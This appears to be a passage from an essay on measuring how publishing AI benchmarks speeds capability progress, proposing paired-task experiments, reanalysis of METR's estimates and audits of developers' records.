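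Suppose scores rise over a year from 30% to 60% on the kinds of work with published tests, and from 30% to 50% on the others. Publication would account for 10 percentage points of the larger gain. At the others' rate of 20 points a year, that is roughly six months of extra progress on the skills with published tests, though much less than six months of extra progress in AI as a whole.

The estimate would be too high if developers moved staff away from the unpublished kinds of work, and too low if practice on the published kinds also improved the others. With enough pairs, the evaluator could make half of them whole tasks and half component skills, and test whether publication speeds up progress on one type more than the other.

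This experiment would miss the effect of investment, because extra money would probably raise scores on all 20 kinds of work. Researchers might be able to study that effect using errors in METR's estimates, which depend partly on which long tasks happen to be in the suite. If METR later measured the same models with more tasks, researchers could see which original estimates had been too high or too low. They could then check whether developers whose models were overestimated had raised more money than developers whose models were underestimated. With so few models and developers, however, they could detect only a large effect.

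Company records may offer an easier way to measure how much a published test speeds developers up. Sellers of training environments know what their customers ordered before and after a benchmark appeared. Developers' documents would show when they first noticed a weakness that a public test later revealed, and whether they had already planned to fix it. An outside auditor with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could compare those dates for a dozen benchmarks and publish only the differences.
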